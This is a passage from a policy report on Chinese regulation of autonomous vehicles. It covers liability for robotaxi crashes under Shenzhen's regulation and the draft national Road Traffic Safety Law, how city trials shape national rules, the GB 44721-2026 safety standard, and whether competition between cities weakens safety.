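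The consultation draft by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization contains other requirements that would help in an outage, though some may differ in the final version:

- A Level 4 car's minimal-risk response must include the ability to change lanes, so that the car need not stop where it happens to be.
- The car needs warning devices for use after a fault or crash, and reflectors for the night.
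- A company without safety officers on board must have a backup control link.
- Every company must have an emergency plan, keep it up to date and hold regular drills.

Being able to change lanes would have been especially useful on Wuhan's elevated roads. A car that stops in the outside lane avoids being hit only if every driver behind it notices it in time.

Article 25 sets out when a company must halt its activity and report to the working group. Of the triggers described earlier, the most relevant to an outage like Wuhan's is a major social impact, which a hundred taxis blocking the main roads would likely have. The injury and airbag triggers might not apply, since no one was hurt in Wuhan and a minor rear-end collision may not set off an airbag.

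The draft rule requires the company to halt "related activities". If the cars share a fault, this should mean the whole fleet. A company might argue that it means only the cars that stopped, or only those running the same software version, and officials would have to decide quickly, before anyone knew the cause.

Under the draft, the working group could also order a company to make corrections after a traffic offence, a crash that its car caused or an unauthorised change to an approved driving system. If the company failed to make them, the group could suspend its trial. The group would have to end the trial if the driving system had a safety hazard that the company could not remove. These grounds make it clearer than the national freeze did what can stop a trial and what a company must do to continue it.

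In the draft, the rescue deadline applied to road tests and demonstration application, while separate city rules governed paid demonstration operation. If the final text keeps that division, Article 15 alone would not cover a large paid service like the one in Wuhan.

Even where it applies, the deadline suits a single breakdown better than many cars breaking down together. In the example of 100 cars and 15 crews, no crew is free again until 20 minutes have passed, so sending a separate crew to every car within 15 minutes would require 100 crews. The company could instead assign several cars to each crew and count all the cars as having a crew dispatched. That might satisfy the rule, but the last passengers would wait just as long.

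## Who answers for violations and crashes

When a driverless taxi runs a red light and injures a cyclist, there can be four legal consequences. The police can impose a traffic fine, which goes to the state. The cyclist can claim compensation. If a defect caused the crash, the car's maker or seller may face a product-liability claim. The officials who issued the taxi's permit can suspend or revoke it. Different bodies decide these matters on different evidence, so one company may pay the fine while another pays the cyclist.

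The rules come from texts with different legal force. Shenzhen's regulation, as amended from 1 July 2026, is law within Shenzhen. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 guides courts nationwide in applying existing law. The revised Road Traffic Safety Law had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and was still a draft in late November, so it is not yet binding.

### A driverless taxi in Shenzhen

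Suppose one company built a driverless Level 4 taxi and another owns and runs it. The taxi is registered with the police. If it commits a traffic violation, the police penalise its owner or manager under Article 51 of Shenzhen's regulation. In this case, that is the operating company. The usual penalty points on a driving licence do not apply.

Under Article 53, the operator also compensates the cyclist if the car's side is responsible for the crash. The cyclist has to show only that the taxi ran the light and caused the injury, not what went wrong in the software. Article 55 lets investigators rely on records from the car, roadside equipment and the government platform.

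After paying, the operator can claim against the maker or seller under Article 54 if a defect caused the harm. A defect is harder to prove because software misreading the light, a dirty camera, or a bad instruction from a remote officer could all have the same result. Article 38 makes the owner or manager responsible for maintaining the driving system, so a dirty camera may be the operator's fault.

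The regulation does not say how the owner and the manager divide liability if they are different companies. According to LexisNexis' *SPC Issues Interpretation on the Application of Law* (2026), a Supreme People's Court interpretation that took effect on 30 June 2026 clarifies who is liable when a vehicle is leased or borrowed. That may help settle the question when a taxi firm leases its cars from a technology company.

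All of this applies only to registered cars (Article 50). For test cars on temporary plates, Article 19 refers to the national testing rules on anything the regulation doesn't cover. Xiamen penalises the human driver, which doesn't settle who is responsible when the car is empty.

An at-fault crash would count against the operator when it next asked Shenzhen for a permit to run a wider trial, regardless of who had compensated the cyclist.

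### The same taxi under the draft national law

Article 97 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would move the traffic penalty from the operator to the manufacturer or importer if the automated function was active. A manufacturer that believed the function was unrelated to the violation would have to prove it. If a remote officer had told the taxi to cross, the proof might be in the operator's logs, so the manufacturer would need the operator's help.

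The article covers violations, not compensation, and Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) also describes it as a rule on traffic violations. The draft's chapter on autonomous vehicles has no special rule on compensating victims, so the general rules would apply. Under those rules, the insurer pays first, up to the limit of the compulsory policy, and the car's side pays the rest if the cyclist was not at fault. In a hypothetical case where the cyclist lost 1 million yuan and the policy covered 200,000, the car's side would owe 800,000. A cyclist who was partly to blame would receive less.

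The manufacturer could therefore receive the fine while the operator paid the cyclist. Article 97 also names the maker of the car, not the supplier of its driving system. A carmaker that installed another company's software would answer to the police for it and would have to recover any fine through its contract with the supplier.

The draft sets small fines of 50 to 200 yuan for an ordinary traffic violation and up to 500 yuan in serious cases. Two hundred yuan is less than the fares from ten 21-yuan rides like the one in Shanghai. These amounts may not apply to manufacturers, because the article that sets them refers to drivers, owners and managers. The Ministry of Public Security and other departments would write the detailed procedure later.

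Article 98 covers the investigation of crashes that happen while the automated function is active. The police could obtain the car's data and would have to use a qualified institution for any technical examination. The manufacturer, the importer or a body acting for them would have to cooperate. The article does not require the operator to cooperate, although a robotaxi company may hold the remote-assistance records.

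Article 99 would require compulsory liability insurance for autonomous vehicles and leave the details to the State Council. It would also encourage manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial cover. Shenzhen already goes further, requiring applicants who register a car to have both compulsory and third-party liability insurance, plus cover for the occupants if the car carries people.

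The State Council would have to decide how to price the compulsory insurance. Under the draft's general rules, owners and managers buy it, and the premium depends on the vehicle's record of violations and crashes. An operator's premium could then rise because of violations the manufacturer was fined for. That might encourage operators to choose safer cars, but they would be paying for the faults of software they cannot change.

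### The same crash at Level 3

In Shenzhen, if a private Level 3 car runs the light while the system is driving, the owner in the driver's seat still takes the penalty and pays the cyclist. Article 35 requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. A driver who has paid can claim against the maker for a defect, but is much less able than a taxi company to investigate one.

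The draft national law would impose the Level 3 penalty on the manufacturer. It defines an autonomous vehicle as one that performs the whole driving task in place of the driver within its operating conditions. This appears to include Level 3, although the draft does not use level numbers.

| | Shenzhen's regulation (in force) | National law (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4: traffic penalty | Owner or manager | Manufacturer or importer |
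| Level 4: compensation | Owner or manager | Car's side, under the general rules |
| Level 3: traffic penalty | Driver | Manufacturer or importer |
| Level 3: compensation | Driver | Car's side, under the general rules |

Under the draft, who is penalised could depend on a one-second difference in when the driver takes over from the car. National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, described crashes in which a driver-assistance system switched itself off a second before impact. If a Level 3 car ran a red light under automated control and returned control to the driver just before hitting a cyclist, the manufacturer would answer for the red light. If the driver had taken over before the stop line, the ordinary rules would apply and the driver would answer for it. The police would need the car's recorder to tell which had happened.

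A person using only driver assistance is still legally the driver. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reported a guiding case that the Supreme People's Court issued in February to settle the point for all courts. A drunk man had used an illegal device to bypass the system's attention checks and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. The trial court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

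### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

The Supreme People's Court described its September opinion as its first set of rules for disputes involving AI. Under Article 11, compensation for road crashes follows the Civil Code and the current Road Traffic Safety Law, with no special liability for autonomous vehicles. A victim can also claim against the producer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

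According to a commentary by court officials, summarised by the financial news outlet Yicai, a court first divides responsibility between the parties to the crash, here the taxi's side and the cyclist. It then looks at the cause to decide who on the taxi's side bears the loss. The cyclist can sue the maker directly, without waiting for the operator to pay and then claim from the maker.

For cars with driver assistance, the opinion lets a victim sue the driver and the maker or seller together when a defect and the driver's fault combined to cause the harm. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares. Suppose the victim is owed 800,000 yuan after insurance, and the court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the driver and 30% to the maker. The driver owes 560,000 and the maker 240,000. If the driver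 has only 100,000, the victim is left 460,000 short, because the maker does not have to cover the driver's share.

The opinion does not extend this rule to autonomous vehicles. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that such a car has no driver whose fault could be combined with the defect, though people in the car might still have some duty to supervise it. Zhang also said that hardly any autonomous vehicles were on the road outside tests and demonstrations, so the court had little experience to draw on.

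Article 11 also lets a court that is establishing the cause of a crash require manufacturers, sellers, operators or others who control the data to provide true and complete event records, "within the necessary scope" according to China Central Television's summary. Courts can already use this power, and it expressly covers operators. Article 98 of the draft law, by contrast, concerns police investigations and names only the manufacturer's side as having to cooperate.

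A duty to hand over records is weaker than a duty to prove one's case. Before the opinion came out, Ji Xuehong, who heads a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, had argued that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof. A cyclist can get the records through the court, but may still need an expert to identify a defect from them. Shenzhen's 30-day storage period may also have run out by then, and the records may no longer exist.

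### Can liability replace prior approval?

One argument for looser permit requirements is that companies will drive carefully if they must pay for the harm they cause. They know their software better than any official, and they can weigh the cost of a fix against that of the crashes it would prevent. Officials could then let cars onto the road sooner and rely on courts to deal with the failures.

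The argument holds only if victims can trace the harm to the company, the company can pay, and the payment is large enough to change its behavior. Suppose an incident causes harm *H*, victims have a probability *q* of proving their claim, and the company and its insurer can pay at most *A*. The expected payment is then *q* × min(*H*, *A*). If victims succeed half the time and the available money covers 40% of the harm, the expected payment is 20% of the harm. A company that considered only this payment would spend far too little on prevention.

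In the red-light case, the harm is easy to trace. The cyclist knows which taxi was involved, the police can get its records, and it broke a clear rule.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Wuhan outage delayed 10,000 people by half an hour each, and that each person's lost time was worth 20 yuan. The total loss would be 200,000 yuan, but nobody would sue for 20 yuan. The draft law defines a traffic accident as an event that causes injury or property loss, so a delay alone would not qualify. If the police treated every stopped car as an unlawful obstruction with serious consequences, the draft's maximum fine of 500 yuan per car would total 50,000 yuan for 100 cars.

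Drivers who ran into the stopped cars would have a better claim, though they might be partly at fault themselves. A single lawsuit might let a court obtain records that neither Baidu nor the authorities have published. But nobody would bring a claim over most of the disruption.

A company's ability to pay for a crash depends largely on conditions officials set in advance. The five million yuan of cover per car in Xiamen's draft would be enough for most single injuries. If one car caused eight million yuan of harm, a large company could pay the other three million, but a newcomer might go bankrupt. Beijing therefore requires companies to show they can pay before they run a pilot service. In the national pilot, the manufacturer applies jointly with the operator, which must meet requirements on crash liability, as the law firm Han Kun explained in 2023.

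Another difficulty is that traffic fines are trivial for a fleet, and insurance spreads the cost of compensation. The company that could prevent the next crash may also not be the one that pays. Shenzhen makes the operator pay, while the draft makes the manufacturer pay only a small fine. The software developer pays a large amount only if someone proves a defect or has a contract that passes the cost on to it.

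Losing a permit can cost an operator much more. If 400 taxis each carried 15 passengers a day at 21 yuan per passenger, an eight-month suspension would cost about 30 million yuan in fares. These figures are illustrative, and the lost profit would be smaller because an idle fleet saves some costs. Still, the lost fares would be about 30 times the cyclist's 1 million yuan, so officials who relied on compensation alone would give up the stronger incentive.

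Unlike permits, liability compensates the cyclist, covers mistakes that no official anticipated, and continues after the last permit stage. The case for lighter permits is strongest for vehicles whose failures are usually minor and easy to trace, such as a slow delivery robot that scrapes parked cars. It is much weaker for a large taxi fleet that relies on one cloud service, because the first serious failure could injure many people before a court hears any case.

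## How city trials become national rules

China's ministries let cities try out rules for driverless cars and later apply some of those rules nationwide. The clearest case came in 2021, when the ministries added trial rides to the national testing rules after nine places had already begun them. In 2026 China issued a mandatory safety standard and published a draft traffic law, but the cities' influence on these is much harder to establish.

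### Experimentation under hierarchy

The best-known account of this method is *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), by the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. It examines how China reorganised its state-owned companies after 1978 despite vested interests and ideological objections. Reformers got round their opponents through a series of policy experiments.

Local officials usually start such a trial because they face a pressing problem or hope for promotion, and a more senior official often backs them. Central leaders permit the trial and can stop it. They then pick out promising results as "model experiences", according to *Institutionalized trial and error*, a later article on the model. Chinese officials call the spread of a successful trial "from point to surface".

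China's method differs from federalism because a city has its powers only as long as the central government allows. In April 2026, the ministries told all local governments to review their trials. American states have powers of their own, so California's regulators did not need Washington's permission to bar Waymo from freeways.

The method also lacks the controls of an experiment, in which a researcher would choose cities at random, apply one rule in some, leave the others unchanged and decide in advance what to measure. Beijing's zone had no comparison city, and officials changed the fleet size, the area and the safety officer's position during the trial. If crashes there became rarer, nobody could tell whether the permit rules, the roadside sensors or better software had made the difference.

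Heilmann also found that trials worked well where political elites could benefit from new kinds of business. The trials largely failed to deliver social goods, which would have needed public supervision and strict central enforcement. Robotaxi trials involve both business and public interests, since cities and companies gain from a larger fleet while other road users carry much of the risk.

Under Xi Jinping, the centre has taken more of the initiative in policy experiments. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe how a central document authorises local governments to experiment in a given direction, and they then try out policies and report back. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues that experimenting has become an obligation for local officials. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, used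 millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

Driverless cars fit both patterns. Beijing issued road-test rules in 2017, before any national ones existed. Most other cities wrote theirs after the ministries issued rules in April 2018, which showed that the central government approved.

### What the centre learns from trials

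The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang tested how well the method informs national policy. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and built a database of 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Policy Experimentation in China*, they looked for two problems. A policy may work better in some places than in others, so the choice of sites matters. Local politicians may also try unusually hard to make a trial succeed.

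According to the 2021 working paper, the trial sites in more than 80% of the experiments were more economically developed than a representative sample would have been. With random selection, the figure would probably have been near half. The economists attribute much of the gap to conflicting incentives at different levels of government. Local politicians also gave the trials extra resources, which other places could not match once the policy went national.

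The central government could still learn the right lesson from trials if it allowed for these advantages. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) concludes that it does not fully do so, and that this may distort national policies. The ministries do reject many ideas, as about 46% of the trial policies never went national, but a ministry that relies on inflated results will sometimes keep the wrong ones.

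Suppose, for illustration, that a policy cuts crashes by 30% in the richest fifth of cities and by 10% in the rest. If all cities count equally, the national average is a cut of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10, or 14%. A ministry that runs its trial only in rich cities will see a 30% cut, or 35% if local officials' extra effort adds five points. Driving more test kilometres in the same cities would not correct this overestimate.

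The study covers many kinds of policy, so it does not show how biased the driverless-car trials are. Their sites do look favoured, because Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen are among the country's richest cities, and Beijing has fitted 600 square kilometres with roadside equipment that a poorer city might not be able to afford. A service that depends on this equipment could do worse in a city without it, even with the same cars.

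Traffic in a big city may be harder to drive in than traffic in a small town, so a good record in central Shanghai could understate how well a car would do in an easier place. Starting where engineers, inspectors and hospitals are close by also makes sense for safety. But it would be a mistake to treat the results as typical. Pingshan guards against this by requiring companies to drive their cars locally before removing the person from the driver's seat, regardless of the cars' record in other cities.

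### How city practice entered the 2021 rules

The best evidence that city trials shaped a national rule is MIIT's drafting note to the 2021 testing rules. In June 2019, three ministries told local authorities to report on their road tests and how the 2018 rules were working. The ministries began revising those rules in November.

By the time the national rules were revised, local governments had gone well beyond the 2018 version. Hainan province and the cities of Changsha and Cangzhou had written provisions for motorway tests, and Guangzhou and Changsha allowed tests with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies including Baidu, WeRide, BMW and the carmaker SAIC had qualified for demonstration applications in various cities. The revised rules added demonstration application to their title, and the consultation draft expressly covered motorways.

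City experience showed that trial rides were feasible, but the ministries allowed them everywhere partly to help companies. The note also cites the industry's strong demand for trials and a State Council document on improving the business environment.

### The first Level 3 approvals

The national pilot for vehicle access and road use, which began in 2023, works in the other direction, with the ministries choosing the models and then trying them in particular cities. By December 2025 they had approved the first two Level 3 models, from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for limited use in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing. *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (Ma, 2026) reported that one was for congested city traffic and the other for highways.

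Sun Hang, chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told Ma that China had for the first time let autonomous vehicles enter the market as formal products. Sun described the approach as starting with low-risk trials in limited conditions before considering wider use. The cities' permit stages work the same way. Other participants reportedly include BYD, Nio and the bus maker Yutong.

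The two sites are the carmakers' home cities, so engineers can reach the cars more easily, but local officials also have a reason to want the trial to go well. Wang and Yang warn about this kind of incentive. Chongqing's steep roads, bridges and tunnels at least make it a demanding place to test.

### The mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4

On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking. MIIT will enforce it through product approval, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

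The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also harder to prove from mileage, because attentive drivers have fatal crashes even more rarely than average drivers.

The comparison is much easier in a single traffic situation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. An attentive driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 36.5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the driver avoids the crash, so the system must too. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the driver still hits them at about 46 kilometres an hour, and a system that did the same might meet the benchmark despite the collision. The reaction time and braking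 rate here are assumptions, not values from the standard. SESEC reports that the standard does set requirements for specific situations.

Before a model goes on sale, officials examine the manufacturer, its safety file and the vehicle.

The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers everything from research to software updates, as well as suppliers and the response to crashes. Regulators can review this system periodically, according to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026).

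The **safety file** is the manufacturer's documented argument and evidence that its system is safe enough. It describes what the system does and how it works, identifies the risks and explains how the manufacturer has reduced them. Xiao and Ge report that a 17-page appendix specifies the file's contents.

A third party confirms the company's claims about the vehicle with track, road and simulation tests. On a track, testers can stage the same dangerous event repeatedly with a dummy pedestrian. On the road, they meet real traffic but have to wait for rare events. Simulation can cover far more variations, but simulated pedestrians behave only as their programmers expected. If five features of a situation, such as speed and distance, each took ten values, there would be 100,000 combinations, and running them all on a track at five minutes each would take 347 days without a break.

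The safety file lets an auditor ask about situations no test car has ever been in, such as a camera failing at night in heavy rain. But the manufacturer writes the file and may leave out a danger nobody there has thought of.

Wuhan's outage raised the question of what a car must do when it loses its connection. The June draft of the standard required the car to respond sensibly on its own. The final text covers remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), but published summaries do not quote its wording on lost communications, so it is unconfirmed whether the final text keeps the draft's requirement unchanged.

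Because MIIT will enforce the standard through product approval, the standard will not automatically cover test cars on temporary plates. A city can apply it to those cars through its own permits. Shanghai's consultation draft would have required cars in demonstration application to meet the technical requirements for national approval, so companies would have had to meet much of the standard before carrying their first passenger.

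### The draft traffic law

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give automated driving its own chapter. Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that this was the first time China had recognised autonomous vehicles in a national law. Zheng argued that the existing rules for ordinary vehicles cannot apply directly because the system now does the driving.

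Article 95 declares state support for road tests, demonstration applications and regular driving by autonomous vehicles. It also applies the ordinary rules, rather than the new chapter, when the automated function is off or the car has only driver assistance.

Article 96 sets the conditions for regular use. Before a manufacturer can get production approval, the car must pass a qualified institution's test of whether it follows traffic rules. Once registered, the car may drive itself within its operating conditions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the function cannot be activated outside them. For example, if a system can handle light rain but not a storm, a driver must not be able to turn it on in a storm. The article does not cover a storm that begins mid-journey, so the car's minimal-risk response would have to handle that.

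The traffic-rule test will probably have its own mandatory standard, which entered public consultation on 3 September 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the standard would take effect 12 months after publication. Under Article 157 of the draft law, an institution that falsified results would face a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, and regulators would tell users to stop using the affected version of the driving system. A pass would show that a car stops at red lights and gives way correctly, but not that it is safe when other people break the rules.

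Article 101 deals with cars already on the road. The Ministry of Public Security and the departments for vehicle products and transport would together organise risk assessments of automated driving functions. If a system posed a road-safety risk, the responsible departments could order the manufacturer or importer to suspend or stop its use, and could require a recall, repair or compensation.

This would give national intervention a firmer legal basis than the permit freeze of 2026, for which no public order is known. It would also let officials stop a dangerous system in every city at once, including in private cars that no operator controls. But the article names manufacturers and importers, not operators. If one company built a taxi and another ran the cloud service that failed, officials might have to send the order to the wrong company or use a different power.

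The draft is still some way from becoming law. It had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 26 September. Caixin reported that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress will now consider the comments and hold further rounds of review. To pass, the bill needs the votes of more than half of all the committee's members. The draft leaves its effective date blank.

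### Which national rules came from cities

A national rule can resemble an earlier city rule because officials copied it, because both came from the same international source, or because there are few sensible ways to solve the problem. The table sorts the main provisions by the evidence for a link to earlier city rules.

| National provision | Earlier city practice | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
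| Demonstration application in the 2021 rules | Nine places already running such trials | Strong: the drafting note cites them |
| Support for tests and demonstrations (draft Article 95) | The same stages in city permits | Indirect: the terms match the 2021 rules |
| Independent test before approval (draft Article 96) | Third-party track tests before road tests | Resemblance only |
| Power to suspend unsafe systems (draft Article 101) | City powers to suspend trials | Resemblance only; product recalls are another possible model |
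| Minimal-risk response (GB 44721-2026) | Shenzhen's 2022 regulation | Resemblance only; a UN regulation is a closer source |
| Traffic penalty for the manufacturer (draft Article 97) | Shenzhen penalises the owner or manager | None: the draft departs from the city rule |

According to MIIT, the standard adds national requirements to the core technical requirements of UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries adopted in June 2026 after work that China led. SESEC notes that the national requirements include test situations suited to Chinese traffic. City trials may have supplied some of those situations, but there is no public record of which ones.

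The timing of the draft law is a little evidence that the city trials influenced it. The Ministry of Public Security's 2021 proposal to revise the law had no separate chapter on automated driving. The draft added one after five more years of trials, during which the cities may have persuaded officials that it was needed. But the technology and the industry also advanced in those years, and the first Level 3 cars went on sale, so officials might have written the chapter anyway.

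Article 97 of the national draft breaks with local practice. A rule like Shenzhen's took effect in Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, in May 2026, but three months later the draft assigned the same penalty to the manufacturer instead. This fits Heilmann's account, in which the centre can reject what a city has tried.

Cities also seem to learn from each other without waiting for the central government. Chongqing's regulation of September 2026 requires cars to keep certain data from around the time of a crash or failure: their position, operating state and driving mode, and video from inside and outside the car. Shenzhen's earlier law lists the same items. Chongqing probably copied them directly, although both cities may have used a common technical source.

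### What would be left for cities to decide

The standard and the draft law mainly settle whether a car model is fit to drive itself. Neither decides whether a company may run 500 taxis in a particular district, so cities would keep much of their control over robotaxis:

- They could choose the roads, areas and times for trials and for paid services.
- They could limit the number of cars and set the ratio of remote officers to cars.
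- They could require experience before granting a permit. Jiangmen, for example, asks for at least 10,000 passengers in demonstration applications before a company can run a paid passenger service with the driver's seat empty.
- They could add checks for local conditions. Chongqing requires manufacturers to assess their systems on mountain roads with sharp bends, tunnels and fog.

A national approval could make some city tests redundant, because a city gains little by repeating track tests that a vehicle model has already passed under the standard. Local test driving would still be useful, since approval covers the model and not the operator's depots, staff or knowledge of the streets. It would also matter for prototypes without national approval, which would probably remain the pilot zones' main work.

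Private cars would be harder for cities to control. Under Article 96, a registered car could drive itself wherever its operating conditions were met. The consultation draft of Beijing's regulations confined all autonomous vehicles to areas and roads the city chose, except where national law provided otherwise. If the traffic law passed unchanged, the owner of a registered Level 3 car in Beijing could argue that the city's list of roads no longer applied to it. The police could still use their ordinary traffic powers to close a road to such cars, but only for a reason connected with that road.

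National rules would affect existing city rules differently. Jiaxing would have to change who pays the traffic penalty because it has no special power to depart from national law, but Shenzhen has that power and might be able to keep its own rule. If it did, a company could run robotaxis in both cities, and the police would fine the manufacturer for running a red light in Jiaxing but the operator for the same offence in Shenzhen.

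## Does competition between cities weaken safety?

Chinese cities compete openly for self-driving companies. In a 2022 drafting note, Shanghai's transport commission wrote that provinces and cities were chasing one another, and named Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Wuhan and Changsha among those improving their policies and promoting paid trials. Officials who want the same companies may offer them easier rules, which would leave other road users with more of the risk. There is strong evidence of this rivalry but only weak evidence that it has made roads more dangerous, because official figures for the four cities do not show crash rates and several local rules have recently become stricter.

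### What a race to the bottom is

In a race to the bottom, cities loosen their rules to win companies from one another, and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen without rivals.

Suppose two cities compete for companies worth 10 units a year, and crashes and disruption do 2 units of harm to a city with strict rules and 4 to a city with loose ones. If both cities are strict, they split the companies equally and each gains 5 − 2 = 3. If only one loosens its rules, it attracts companies worth 8 and gains 8 − 4 = 4, while the strict city gains 2 − 2 = 0. If both loosen, each gains 5 − 4 = 1. Each city does better by loosening its rules whatever the other does, so both loosen and gain 1, although each would gain 3 if both stayed strict.

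The result depends on the numbers. If the only city with loose rules attracted companies worth 6 units, its net gain would be 2, less than the 3 it had under strict rules, and the race would not start. The same would happen if loose rules did 6 units of harm to a city through crashes and disruption.

Some policies only look like a race to lower safety standards. Beijing had no other city's rules to undercut when it wrote the first road-test rules in 2017. A city may lose no safety when it stops repeating tests that another city has already done. A city may also accept a known risk for a benefit, as Wuhan arguably did with a large fleet that gathers evidence quickly. A rule is part of a race if the city would have chosen a different one had no other city wanted the companies. Officials seldom publish their motives, so researchers usually have to infer them from the timing and content of the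 rules.

The argument that such a race is under way in China has five premises:

1. Cities gain from hosting self-driving companies.
2. Companies can choose between cities.
3. Looser rules attract them.
4. Looser rules raise risk.
5. The central government does not correct this in time.

### What cities and their officials gain

Shenzhen's intelligent-vehicle industry added 51.1 billion yuan to the economy in 2022, up 46.1% from 2021, according to the Qianhai Authority, which runs a business district there. The city also had about a fifth of China's roughly 4,000 companies connected with autonomous driving, and planned to have more than 1,000 driverless vehicles on its roads by the end of 2025. Shanghai's 2021 implementing measures for road tests list support for a "world-class" car industry centre among their purposes. Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots*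 (2026) reported that Guangdong's economic planners included trials of Level 3 cars in a plan to raise consumption.

The best objection is that robotaxis account for only a small part of these gains. Most of the money is probably in making cars and parts, and a factory does not need its city to be lenient with robotaxi permits.

Officials may also gain personally, because the Communist Party controls their promotions and may reward economic growth. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied the careers of 254 provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Economic growth one standard deviation above the average raised a leader's chance of promotion by about 15% and cut the chance of removal by about 30%. However, in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu studied members of the Party's Central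 Committee and found no evidence that strong growth earned a higher rank. Education, provincial tax revenue and ties to senior leaders mattered more.

Studies may disagree partly because they examine different levels of government. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018) that economic performance counted for more in promotions at lower levels. City and district officials write most pilot-zone rules, so the incentive may be stronger for them than studies of provincial leaders suggest.

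Promotions can also depend on safety. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, 2017) examines a programme that set ceilings on accidental deaths for each province from 2004. Exceeding a ceiling harmed officials' chances of promotion. Far fewer provinces reported totals just above their ceiling than just below it, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. But deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. A robotaxi outage like Wuhan's, in which police reported no injuries, would not count towards such a ceiling.

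### Whether companies can choose

Large companies already work in several cities at once, and Baidu kept expanding elsewhere while its Wuhan cars stood idle. A company waiting for a permit in one city can send its next batch of cars to another.

But a robotaxi can only earn fares where its passengers are. A company that avoided Shanghai because of its rules would give up one of the country's largest taxi markets. Pony.ai stayed there even though it needed about four years to get from its first rides to driverless paid ones. The largest cities can therefore set strict rules with less risk of driving companies away. Smaller cities have less to offer, so they are under more pressure to make their terms attractive.

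This pressure may be strongest between districts of the same city, because a company can move its depot a few kilometres and keep its staff. In March 2026 Minhang, a district of Shanghai, announced a plan to open all its roads to tests, according to City News Service's *Minhang district to open all roads for autonomous driving testing* (2026). It had opened 124 roads so far, totalling 327 kilometres. Officials announced the plan at an investment promotion conference, and the district also offers subsidies.

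### Whether easier rules attract them

The Minhang announcement shows that officials expect road access to attract companies, but not that it does. Shenzhen was the first city to legislate, yet by late 2024 Baidu had a larger fleet in Wuhan. The reason may have been easier permits, or it may have been wide roads, money or an eager local partner.

Shenzhen's experience in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Momenta received one of the first permits after the freeze, for trials in the city, and The Star, reprinting Bloomberg, noted that Shenzhen had lowered barriers to entry. But other cities began issuing permits again in the same month, so Momenta might have received its permit without the new law.

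Cities can also compete without weakening safety rules, by paying subsidies, installing roadside sensors or processing paperwork faster. Sun Yin, the company chairman in Shanghai's Changning district who asked for a platform to track cars in real time, also asked for "one-stop services for approvals and oversight", Lu reported. A company might value a quick, predictable decision more than a lower safety standard.

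### Whether easier rules raise risk

Some easier rules could clearly weaken safety, such as letting one remote safety officer oversee three cars instead of one. Suppose 100 cars stop at once, their connections still work, and an officer needs five minutes to get each one moving. With one officer per car, all of them would be moving again in five minutes, but with one for every three cars, the company's 34 officers would need 15 minutes.

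Other changes would make little difference, because a weaker rule raises risk only if the old one was preventing harm. For example, a requirement of 30,000 kilometres without an at-fault crash rules out a crash rate above about one per 10,000 kilometres. If a city halved the requirement, the evidence would rule out only rates above about one per 5,000 kilometres. Neither limit is much use for estimating the risk of deaths.

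Research on other Chinese industries gives stronger reasons for concern. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang compared worker deaths at Chinese companies with and without political connections. The death rate at connected companies was two to three times as high, and the pattern held when they compared the same company at different times. In years without a fatal accident, connected companies also had fewer reports of major safety violations, which suggests they were avoiding the cost of compliance. The gap was smaller in provinces where officials' promotions depended on safety targets.

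In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie studied reforms that moved control of coal mine safety between central and local government. They found that death rates were higher under local control and attributed this to collusion between regulators and mining companies.

Both studies suggest that enforcement suffers when officials are close to the companies they supervise. This is relevant to the pilot zones, where the agency that promotes the industry often leads the working group that confirms the trials. However, neither study isolates the effect of competition between cities. Coal mines cannot move to a neighbouring city, so competition for companies that can relocate is unlikely to explain the mining deaths.

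### Whether the central government steps in in time

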